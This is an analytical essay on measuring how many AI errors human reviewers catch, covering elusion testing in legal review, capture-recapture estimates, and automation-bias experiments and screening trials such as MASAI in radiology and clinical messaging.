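A random sample can reveal missed errors even if nobody complains. Lawyers have used such samples for years in document review, where each side in a lawsuit must hand over the relevant documents from collections that can run to millions. Typically, software ranks the documents by likely relevance, people read the highest-ranked ones, and the rest go into a discard pile. In an elusion test, reviewers draw a random sample from that pile and count the relevant documents in it. The "elusion rate" is the share of the pile that is relevant. "Recall", the counterpart of the catch rate, is the share of all relevant documents that the review found.

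People often confuse the residual error rate with the catch rate. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The review marks 100,000 documents as relevant and gets 55,000 of them right. Of the 900,000 documents it discards, 5% are relevant. This elusion rate of 5% seems low, but it amounts to 45,000 documents, so the review missed 45% of the relevant ones. Similarly, an insurer who finds that only 0.7% of approved letters are wrong knows the residual error rate but not the catch rate, which could be 30%, as in the earlier example, or 95%.

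An elusion test may also sample the wrong documents. In the Redgrave study, the human team's software tested the documents it had set aside, found none that were relevant and reported a recall of 100%. The blind expert's sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%. Cameron explains that when a human reviewer wrongly marked a relevant document as irrelevant, it wasn't among the documents the software had set aside, so the test could never draw it. The software also learned from these wrong labels. So the test measured the software's misses but not the reviewers' misses, which a study of human review needs to count.

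O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, studied reviews in an Irish lawsuit. According to ACEDS, elusion testing gave a recall of 94% in one comparison and 91% in another, while wider samples gave 65% and 55%. US courts handling lawsuits over insulin prices and Uber have refused to accept an elusion sample alone and ordered the defendants to also sample the documents that people had read. The ACEDS article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from tougher tests, but Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the software company Relativity, also recommend sampling the whole collection.

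Even a well-designed sample can give imprecise results when errors are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a random sample of 100 items that contains two defects. If the reviewer misses one of them, the measured catch rate drops from 100% to 50%. Auditors can draw more of the items likely to contain defects, then reweight the results to match the real proportions. If they use a simple random sample instead and find no errors in 300 items, they can be 95% confident, by a statistical rule of thumb, that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. An insurer sending 100,000 letters could still have about 1,000 wrong ones at that rate.

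### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

When two people review the same material separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 errors appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second reviewer's 24 errors, or 75%. If the first reviewer also found 75% of all the errors, there are 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 in total. Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about four remain.

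The general formula is:

total errors ≈ first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds ÷ shared finds

This is called capture-recapture, a name from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) traces the version for proofreaders to the mathematician George Pólya and proves that it becomes reliable when there are many errors and the readers are independent. Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026).

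With only a few dozen errors, chance strongly affects the estimate. If the two reviewers had found 16 errors in common instead of 18, the estimated total would have been 45, with seven errors still missing instead of four.

The more serious weakness is that the formula assumes the reviewers find errors independently. Suppose the text contains 60 errors, of which 40 are ordinary and 20 are ones neither reviewer can recognize. The reviewers find 30 and 24 of the ordinary errors, with 18 in common, just as before. The formula again estimates 40 errors in total, with four missed, but the reviewers have actually missed 24, and their joint catch rate is 60% instead of 90%. Their lists would look the same in either case. More generally, when reviewers tend to find and miss the same errors, their lists overlap more, and the larger overlap makes the formula's estimate too low.

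Two doctors with the same training are likely to miss the same errors, as are two people who have both read the AI's explanation. A review of French health databases, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, notes that researchers need at least one more source to test whether two sources depend on each other. A third reviewer helps only if that person doesn't share the blind spot. The opposite bias occurs if one reviewer concentrates on figures and the other on citations, because they will find few of the same errors and the formula will overestimate the total.

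False alarms also inflate the estimate, because they add to each reviewer's finds but rarely to the overlap between reviewers. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) simulated a related method on 1,000 pairs of records, of which 100 were duplicates. When workers wrongly flagged 1% of the non-duplicate pairs, the method overestimated the number of duplicates by more than 30%. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* compares false alarms to the "ghost" animals that ecologists mistakenly record when they misread a genetic sample. Someone should therefore confirm each reported error before it enters the formula.

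### Override rate and review time

Organizations often report how frequently reviewers change the AI's output, because their software records it automatically. This override rate doesn't measure how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch. If an AI gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, two reviewers can both have an override rate of 10% even though one caught all 10 errors and the other missed them all and added 10 more by overriding correct cases.

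The override rate can still reveal that a reviewer isn't checking the output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing it with the machine's measured error rate, on the grounds that someone who never overrides a fallible machine can't be checking it. More generally, the override rate limits how many errors a reviewer can catch, which is why Nina Kottler talks to radiologists who agree with the AI too often. The comparison needs a fair number of cases, though, because with an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, a perfect reviewer would have nothing to override in about 60% of batches of 50.

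Review time can also show only that a review was inadequate. A very short time, like the ten seconds a former Cigna doctor described for fifty denials, rules out a real review. But a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a record may still overlook the sentence that matters, while another with a better tool may find it in two.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, shows why timing is hard to interpret even when it changes. In his model of checking, a worker who knows the AI's true error rate spends less time checking as the AI improves. The residual error rate stays the same until the AI is good enough that checking no longer pays. A worker who overestimates the AI also spends less time, but lets more errors through. Timing data alone can't separate these two workers. Lijo tested the second case on an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. When he told it that the drafting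 AI erred ten times less often than it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. (The experiment doesn't show how strongly people would react.)

Convenient measures are also common in the medical literature. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies of AI-written medical reports and found that the studies reported significant errors and omissions inconsistently. They judged none of the studies to be at low risk of bias.

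### Compared with what?

A hospital deciding whether to keep using AI drafts should compare the error rate of reviewed drafts with that of radiologists working alone, rather than with zero errors. If an audit finds errors in 3% of the reports that radiologists have edited from AI drafts, and radiologists working alone make errors in 5% of reports, abandoning the AI will harm more patients.

Lijo gives a way to measure this. A study randomly assigns tasks to people with and without the AI, and an auditor then examines the finished work without knowing which group produced it. "Excess escapes" are the share of finished work with a defect in the AI group minus the share in the unaided group. The number is negative if a smaller share of the AI group's work has a defect. Both groups need the same blind audit, because auditors who search harder for errors in AI-assisted work will find more of them.

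The share of finished reports that are wrong depends on how many AI drafts were wrong to begin with, as well as on the reviewers' catch rate. If 6% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, 3% of the finished reports are wrong. If 40% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of those, 4% of the finished reports are wrong, even though the reviewers caught a larger share of the errors.

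The baseline can change what a result means. In one chest X-ray study in the review by Huang, Zhu and Ni, 18.5% of AI reports had missed findings, but so did 17.8% of radiologists' own reports. In the Redgrave study, the AI workflow missed 12% of the relevant documents, while the human team missed 36%. For the insurer, the comparison with 700 wrong letters depends on who used to write the additional 90,000 letters. If people wrote them and got 3% wrong, the old arrangement let through 280 + 2,700 = 2,980 wrong letters. If nobody needed those additional letters, the new system has caused 420 more errors than the old one.

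When an AI tool saves time but leaves more errors, someone has to decide how to weigh the errors against the time saved. Lijo gives the example of a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but adds three escaped errors per hundred tasks. It saves time overall only if dealing with an escaped error takes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03). Fixing a wrong colour on a slide probably takes less than that, but the harm from a missed cancer can't be measured in minutes.

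Reviewed AI drafts can contain fewer errors than unaided work even if the review catches nothing. If people alone make errors in 5% of a hospital's reports, the AI alone makes them in 2%, and the AI with a reviewer also makes them in 2%, the improvement comes from the AI and the reviewer adds nothing. To detect this, a study needs a third group, in which auditors examine the AI's drafts before anyone corrects them.

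## Experiments with wrong AI advice and planted errors in medicine

Many of the experiments that give doctors wrong AI advice use mammograms (breast X-rays), because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up shows which women had cancer. The specialists who interpret the images, called readers, either recall a woman for more tests or clear her. A reader's sensitivity is the share of cancers they detect, and their specificity is the share of healthy women they clear.

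### Cancers that the AI left unmarked

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial tool from Lunit. The tool marks suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100, and readers saw every mark that scored at least 10. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many of the tool's real mistakes: 14 cancers it had failed to mark and 14 healthy women in whom it had marked something. The tool was right about the other 32 cases, 26 of which were cancers.

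On the 14 unmarked cancers, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. The same readers had found most of these cancers six weeks earlier, so the tumours weren't too faint to see.

Eye tracking partly explains the missed cancers. In these cases, readers' eyes came to rest on the image 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers missed the tumour because they searched less when the tool failed to highlight the right area. But this rate fell by only about 6%, while the share of cancers missed roughly doubled. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and decided it was probably harmless because the tool hadn't marked it.

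The researchers also reported that readers changed how they searched only when the AI was wrong. This is odd, because readers could not tell when it was wrong. Readers may well search less whenever the tool marks nothing, but the set contained only six healthy women whom the tool had correctly left unmarked, too few to show this effect.

A weakness of the design is that every reader used the AI in the second round. If readers had simply become more reluctant to recall women by then, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, and both happened. Having half the readers start with the AI would have separated its effect from that of rereading the cases.

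### Why false alarms did less harm

The tool's false alarms didn't mislead readers in the same way. Readers were more accurate with the tool on the 14 healthy women it had falsely marked. Median specificity for these women rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so the typical reader cleared three of them without the tool and five or six with it.

One mammogram reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why. The woman was healthy, but the tool had marked three regions, two with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Before they saw the tool's marks, six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious in her images. With AI, only two did. The low scores apparently reassured them. The study counted every mark as a positive result, but a reader may take a score of 10 to mean that a region is probably fine.

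A false mark is also easier to check than a missing one, since the reader can compare the marked region with the other view of the same breast and dismiss it. Readers working alone had already recalled most of these 14 women, so false marks could hardly have made the result much worse. Readers didn't examine the false marks with special care, either. Their fixations in these cases were slightly shorter with AI (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56), which Taib and colleagues interpret as a quicker, more superficial review.

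*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found the same asymmetry in a larger study of mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently and discussed any case that either had flagged, first without AI and six weeks later with Lunit's tool. After seeing the AI's result, they changed a positive reading to a negative one 168 times and a negative reading to a positive one only six times.

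Of the 168 changes to negative, 111 were correct, but in the other 57 the woman had cancer. Most changes were in cases the radiologists had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, and they hardly ever changed a 4 or a 5 to negative. After discussion, the team's sensitivity was 75% with AI and 81% without it, while its specificity was 86% with AI and 67% without. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had previously found and found 16 they had previously missed.

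Part of this shift may be a correction. The radiologists who originally read the same mammograms, during ordinary screening years earlier, had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists in the experiment gradually realized that the set contained a lot of cancer and became more suspicious. The AI, which the researchers had calibrated for ordinary screening, then pulled them back towards its own threshold. In a clinic, where readers start out less suspicious, this correction would be smaller.

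Searching less of an image is sometimes reasonable. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 eye-tracking study, found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Focusing this way saves effort when the AI has marked the cancer, but it makes radiologists more likely to miss a cancer elsewhere.

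Whether readers gain overall therefore depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. Suppose it misses 20% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity for those drops by 32 percentage points, as it did in the study by Taib and colleagues. To make up for this, the AI would have to raise their sensitivity for the other 80% by eight points. If it misses only 10%, a rise of less than four points is enough. The balance can be favourable: in Sweden's MASAI screening trial, AI-supported reading detected more cancers than standard reading, according to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*

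Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to reduce missed cancers first, because readers can dismiss false alarms. They also advise against increasing the number of marks. Readers took a median of 34 seconds for cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds for cases with none. Lowering the score at which the tool marks a region can reduce missed cancers but produces more marks, so manufacturers need a more accurate model to follow both recommendations.

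### Wrong ratings and experience

An earlier experiment found much larger effects without using a real AI. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested rating they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

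When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group chose the right rating only 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced group 24.8%, and the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, 45.5%.

These figures compare accuracy under wrong advice with accuracy under right advice, rather than with accuracy under no advice, so they don't show how much the wrong advice lowered accuracy. If the least experienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, then about 20 points of the 60-point gap came from right advice raising their accuracy and about 40 from wrong advice lowering it.

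The experiment also suggests that false alarms can do harm. When the suggested rating was too high, the least experienced radiologists followed it significantly more than the other groups did. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 1.2 for the very experienced radiologists. Taib and colleagues tested mostly experienced readers, using a tool that marked regions instead of proposing a rating. Junior doctors may be less able to dismiss a false alarm, especially when the software states a conclusion.

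A doctor can also read the image correctly and still follow bad advice about what to do next. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee doctors in breast imaging wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where the trainees had identified the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. An experiment that scored only the category would have missed most of this harm. The trainees chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

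### Heatmaps and training

One proposed safeguard is to show doctors what the AI based its answer on. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested this in 2024 with six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience (*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, 2026). The radiologists read 200 mammograms in three phases, at least a month apart. They worked alone, then with an AI's rating, and then with the rating and a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the model. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, so that they were wrong but plausible.

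Without heatmaps, the radiologists followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases (65 of 180) when they saw it before making their own judgment. When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct judgment in 33.9% (61 of 180). AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that these rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2% with heatmaps. For altered ratings shown first, the least experienced pair's rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced pair's rate was 30.0% without heatmaps, and with heatmaps they still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases. There were only two radiologists at each level, so the differences might reflect the individuals more than their experience.

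The order in which the radiologists saw the rating made little difference. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane tells trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's, and calls this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring. His own experiment gives this advice little support, since seeing the rating second reduced the rate of mistakes by only about two percentage points. The advantage may be smaller still, because some of the radiologists who saw the rating first would have made the same mistake alone.

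The heatmap result is more impressive, but there are two reasons to doubt it would hold for real AI errors. The radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last phase, when they were reading the same 200 mammograms for the third time and had already seen many bad ratings. Also, the researchers altered the model's ratings, but the heatmaps presumably still showed what the model had responded to, so a radiologist could notice that the two didn't match. When a model makes its own mistake, the rating and heatmap both come from the same faulty analysis and may well agree.

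Other experiments are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. Radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues could also turn a heatmap on and off, as pictures in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* show, but wrong suggestions still misled them. Pesapane himself warns that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

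Teaching doctors about AI doesn't reliably protect them from its errors either. In a randomized trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the chatbot's advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, even though only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot. Every participant had taken the course, as Sánchez points out, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

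### Errors in drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area found mistakes in ready-to-send messages drafted by AI. Each physician reviewed and edited replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

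PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians reviewing four AI-generated drafts missed two thirds of the errors on average. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only five noticed the one involving a child. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

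Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in.

The study had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so it measures how well physicians reviewed the drafts but not whether the drafts made their replies worse. A physician writing from scratch would be unlikely to make the same misspelling as the AI, but might well give outdated vaccination advice or fail to recognize the child's condition.

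Doctors in real clinics use far fewer drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, including several from hospitals where the software was in live use. In three of these, clinicians used between 12% and 20% of the drafts overall. In one, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. If they discard mostly bad drafts, fewer errors will reach patients than the experiment suggests. But doctors presumably use the drafts that look right to them, and a draft with an omission like the one about the child may still look right.

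The share of faulty drafts also matters. Four of the 18 drafts in the experiment, or 22%, contained significant errors. In one study reviewed by Hu and colleagues, physicians judged that about 7% of AI drafts written for hypothetical cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. The 7% figure covers only the gravest errors and comes from an early model, GPT-4. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often current drafts are wrong.

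### Errors in drafted CT reports

In a small experiment, radiologists kept their accuracy despite errors in AI-written drafts. For *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) asked one board-certified radiologist and two residents to report on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started from a draft for half the scans and from a standard template for the other half. The researchers had GPT-4 write the drafts from the findings in the original reports and add one to three errors to half of the drafts. An independent radiologist then checked the final reports for clinically significant errors.

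The drafts reduced the median time per report by 24%, from 573 seconds to 435. The final reports averaged 0.27 significant errors when readers used a draft (about eight errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 when they used a template (about 11 in 29). This difference could easily be due to chance.

This result is favourable to review, but the study was too small to show that accuracy stayed the same. A moderate increase in errors could have gone undetected, particularly in the roughly 15 reports that began with a faulty draft. Acosta and colleagues don't report how many of the planted errors the readers corrected, so the study gives no catch rate either. They call it a pilot and recommend a larger trial with real AI drafts. (Four of the seven, including the senior researcher, worked part-time for a radiology AI company.)

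The standard template may explain part of the result. It comes filled in with normal findings, such as "no pericardial effusion," and the radiologist changes whatever is abnormal. A radiologist who overlooks an abnormality therefore leaves a false statement in the report even without AI. A draft with one or two errors may need fewer corrections than a template that describes a sick patient as healthy.

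The CT readers also had advantages that the primary care physicians lacked. The scan opened automatically beside the draft, so they could check each statement against it. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, correct or not, which showed them where to look for false findings but not for missing ones. They spent several minutes on each scan. To correct the message about the sick child, a physician had to notice that a plausible reply left out a diagnosis.

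Reviewers may do even better when they already know what the text should say. *For the record*, a literature review on AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The doctor who dictated a note or spoke to the patient can compare the text with their own memory. But omissions remain particularly hard to identify, according to the paper.

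### From the experiment to the clinic

These experiments give good evidence that wrong AI output changes expert judgment. Readers using the AI missed cancers they had found on their own, and radiologists gave up correct ratings after seeing altered ones. Wrong advice from humans may have a similar effect. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians saw the same incorrect advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount.

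The experiments don't show how often wrong AI advice misleads doctors in practice, largely because their AI had such high error rates. It was wrong in 47% of cases in Taib and colleagues' experiment and 30% in Pesapane and colleagues'. If doctors follow a third of wrong ratings, an AI that is wrong 30% of the time will mislead them in ten cases out of 100, compared with one in 100 for an AI that is wrong 3% of the time.

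A trial with an AI that made fewer errors found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, published in 2026, compares pathologists' diagnoses of lung tissue with and without AI. The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. In 12 of these, pathologists lost accuracy by adopting the wrong prediction. That is 10% of the AI's errors and 0.2% of all observations. The AI improved diagnoses more often than it made them worse.

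But doctors may be more likely to miss an error if the AI is usually right. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues, worries that even experienced readers who are used to a good tool may not notice when a software update makes it worse. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases. The low rate in the lung trial is some evidence against this worry, but its task was different. A better test would give comparable doctors the same cases and the same errors, and vary only how often the AI is wrong on the other cases.

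The studies also tested few people, even when they collected many readings. The heatmap experiment produced 360 readings with altered ratings in each AI phase, but they came from six people at one hospital, so one unusually trusting radiologist could shift the result considerably. The CT study had only three readers. Two of them saved time on average with the drafts, but the third took longer.

The mammogram and message experiments also lacked the pressures of a clinic, since no patient depended on the answers. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 pathology experiment, tested the effect of one such pressure, limited time. Experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they revised their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and overturning a correct judgment in 38. Time pressure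 didn't make experts overturn correct judgments more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

Much of the AI in these experiments is now old, and some of it was simulated. Better models make fewer mistakes, so old experiments are a poor guide to how many errors reviewers face today. They tell us more about how people respond to an error, since the radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were reacting to a suggestion, not to the quality of the software behind it. But the errors that remain in a better model may be harder to recognize than a misspelled medicine or a rating that a researcher has moved by one category.

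## What screening trials and report audits show about review in practice

Experiments with deliberately wrong AI output show how reviewers respond to an error. To find out whether patients end up better or worse off, researchers have to use the AI in a clinic, where reviewers face the errors it actually makes, at the rate it makes them. The MASAI trial did this with 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme.

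### How MASAI divided the work

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden, as in much of Europe. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women either to this standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial AI tool. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the trial's first report, describes the procedure.

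The tool gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the tool could also mark suspicious areas. Radiologists saw the score from the start but looked at the images without the marks first. The tool also flagged about 1% of mammograms as extra high risk. Only radiologists could recall a woman for more tests, and they had instructions to recall everyone in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

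The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose the group, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the results.

Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (46,345 versus 83,231). Lång and colleagues estimate that this saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's time, assuming 50 mammograms an hour, but they didn't time the work.

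### What the trial found

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers found between screenings or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Only some result from reading mistakes. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026). The numbers of women and cancers below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

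| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the evidence for a reduction is weak because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University nonetheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading wouldn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded. This is still a good result for a method that needs little more than half the readings.

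The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively, which makes them weaker evidence than the main result.

The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is easy to misread. The trial defined sensitivity as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening than the control group, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, most of the extra 76 would probably not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Some of these women may benefit from earlier treatment, while others may have had a growth that would never have harmed them. If screening had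 found only 262 cancers in the AI group, as it did in the control group, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 76%.

The first report gives some reason for concern that AI-supported reading may detect harmless growths. Of the 41 extra cancers that AI-supported reading had found by then, 22 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never spread. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three main reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

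### How the trial could succeed despite misleading prompts

Experienced readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues missed far more cancers when the AI left them unmarked. MASAI doesn't contradict this, because its AI left cancers unmarked much less often. Taib and colleagues chose their cases so that the tool had failed to mark 14 of 40 cancers. MASAI's AI group had found 244 cancers by the first report, and only six of them had scores of 1 to 7, too low for the tool to show any marks.

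If these low scores halved the number of such cancers that radiologists found, roughly as the missing marks did in the experiment, the radiologists would have missed six cancers because of the AI. But overall, radiologists found 41 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, so the harm could be real but much smaller than the benefit.

This calculation is rough because it leaves out cancers that the tool scored highly but marked in the wrong place, and because most mammograms in the AI group also had one reader instead of two. It also includes only cancers that somebody found. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, reports that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. The AI therefore did worse on the cancers that radiologists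 had also missed, though many of these may not have been visible yet.

Lång and colleagues also hoped to use automation bias. They expected a low score to make radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women and a high score to make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. But the radiologists didn't always follow the score. They recalled 189 of the 490 women whose mammograms the tool flagged as extra high risk, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. They cleared the other 301 despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. The first report came too early to tell how many of those 301 decisions were right.

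MASAI tested the tool, the radiologists and the division of work together, so its results don't show how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. To answer part of that question, the researchers are now running the same AI on the control group's mammograms, according to Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. They can then compare radiologists who saw a low AI score with radiologists who read similar images without one.

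### A hint from Germany

A German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), already allows a crude version of that comparison. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI software. The AI tagged 57% of mammograms as "normal". If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to look again.

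When at least one of the two radiologists used the software, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal, or 13 per 100,000. When neither used it, they found 25 in 107,164 mammograms that the AI had also classed as normal, or 23 per 100,000. If the tag caused the whole difference, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the other radiologist might have found some.

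The figure of 16 could be badly wrong. It rests on 45 cancers, and the radiologists were not randomly assigned to use the AI. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a "normal" mammogram may have switched to the other software, which had better tools for examining it. That would move cancers out of the AI group even though the radiologists had not missed them.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The difference could reflect automation bias or a sensible use of time, since the tagged mammograms contained very few cancers. Radiologists rejected more than half of the 2,233 alerts they saw. When the study came out, nobody knew how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

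After adjusting for which radiologists used the software and on which mammograms, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that AI support raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, with a similar recall rate. Their result agrees with MASAI's, though they studied a different tool and many more radiologists.

### What senior radiologists miss in human drafts

Review also misses errors when no AI is involved. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 95,582 X-ray, CT and MRI reports at a hospital in Kunming, China. Junior radiologists had drafted the reports and senior radiologists had checked them. Two other senior radiologists then reread the text and found at least one error in 4,431 reports, or 4.6%.

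The auditors looked for five kinds of error, all visible in the report text. For example, a report might describe a clear fracture line and then conclude that there was no definite fracture, name the left leg instead of the right, or give a size in centimetres instead of millimetres. Some errors were trivial, such as a misnumbered list, and the audit didn't rate their severity. The auditors saw no scans, so they couldn't count findings that a report had missed. The full residual error rate was therefore probably higher than 4.6%. Nobody counted the errors in the original drafts, so the share that the senior radiologists caught is unknown.

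Wang and colleagues then gave 300 of the faulty reports, containing 335 errors, to three other radiologists, who had to find and correctly categorize each error. The radiologist with ten years' experience did so for 67% of the errors, the one with six years for 53% and the one with three years for 45%. Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so for 96%, taking about six seconds per report compared with about a minute for the radiologists.

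These percentages understate how many errors the radiologists noticed. If a radiologist noticed that a report named the wrong leg but labelled the error "wrong word" instead of "wrong side", it counted as a miss. The radiologists also worked without the scans, and every error in the test had already been missed by a senior colleague, so these errors were probably harder to spot than average.

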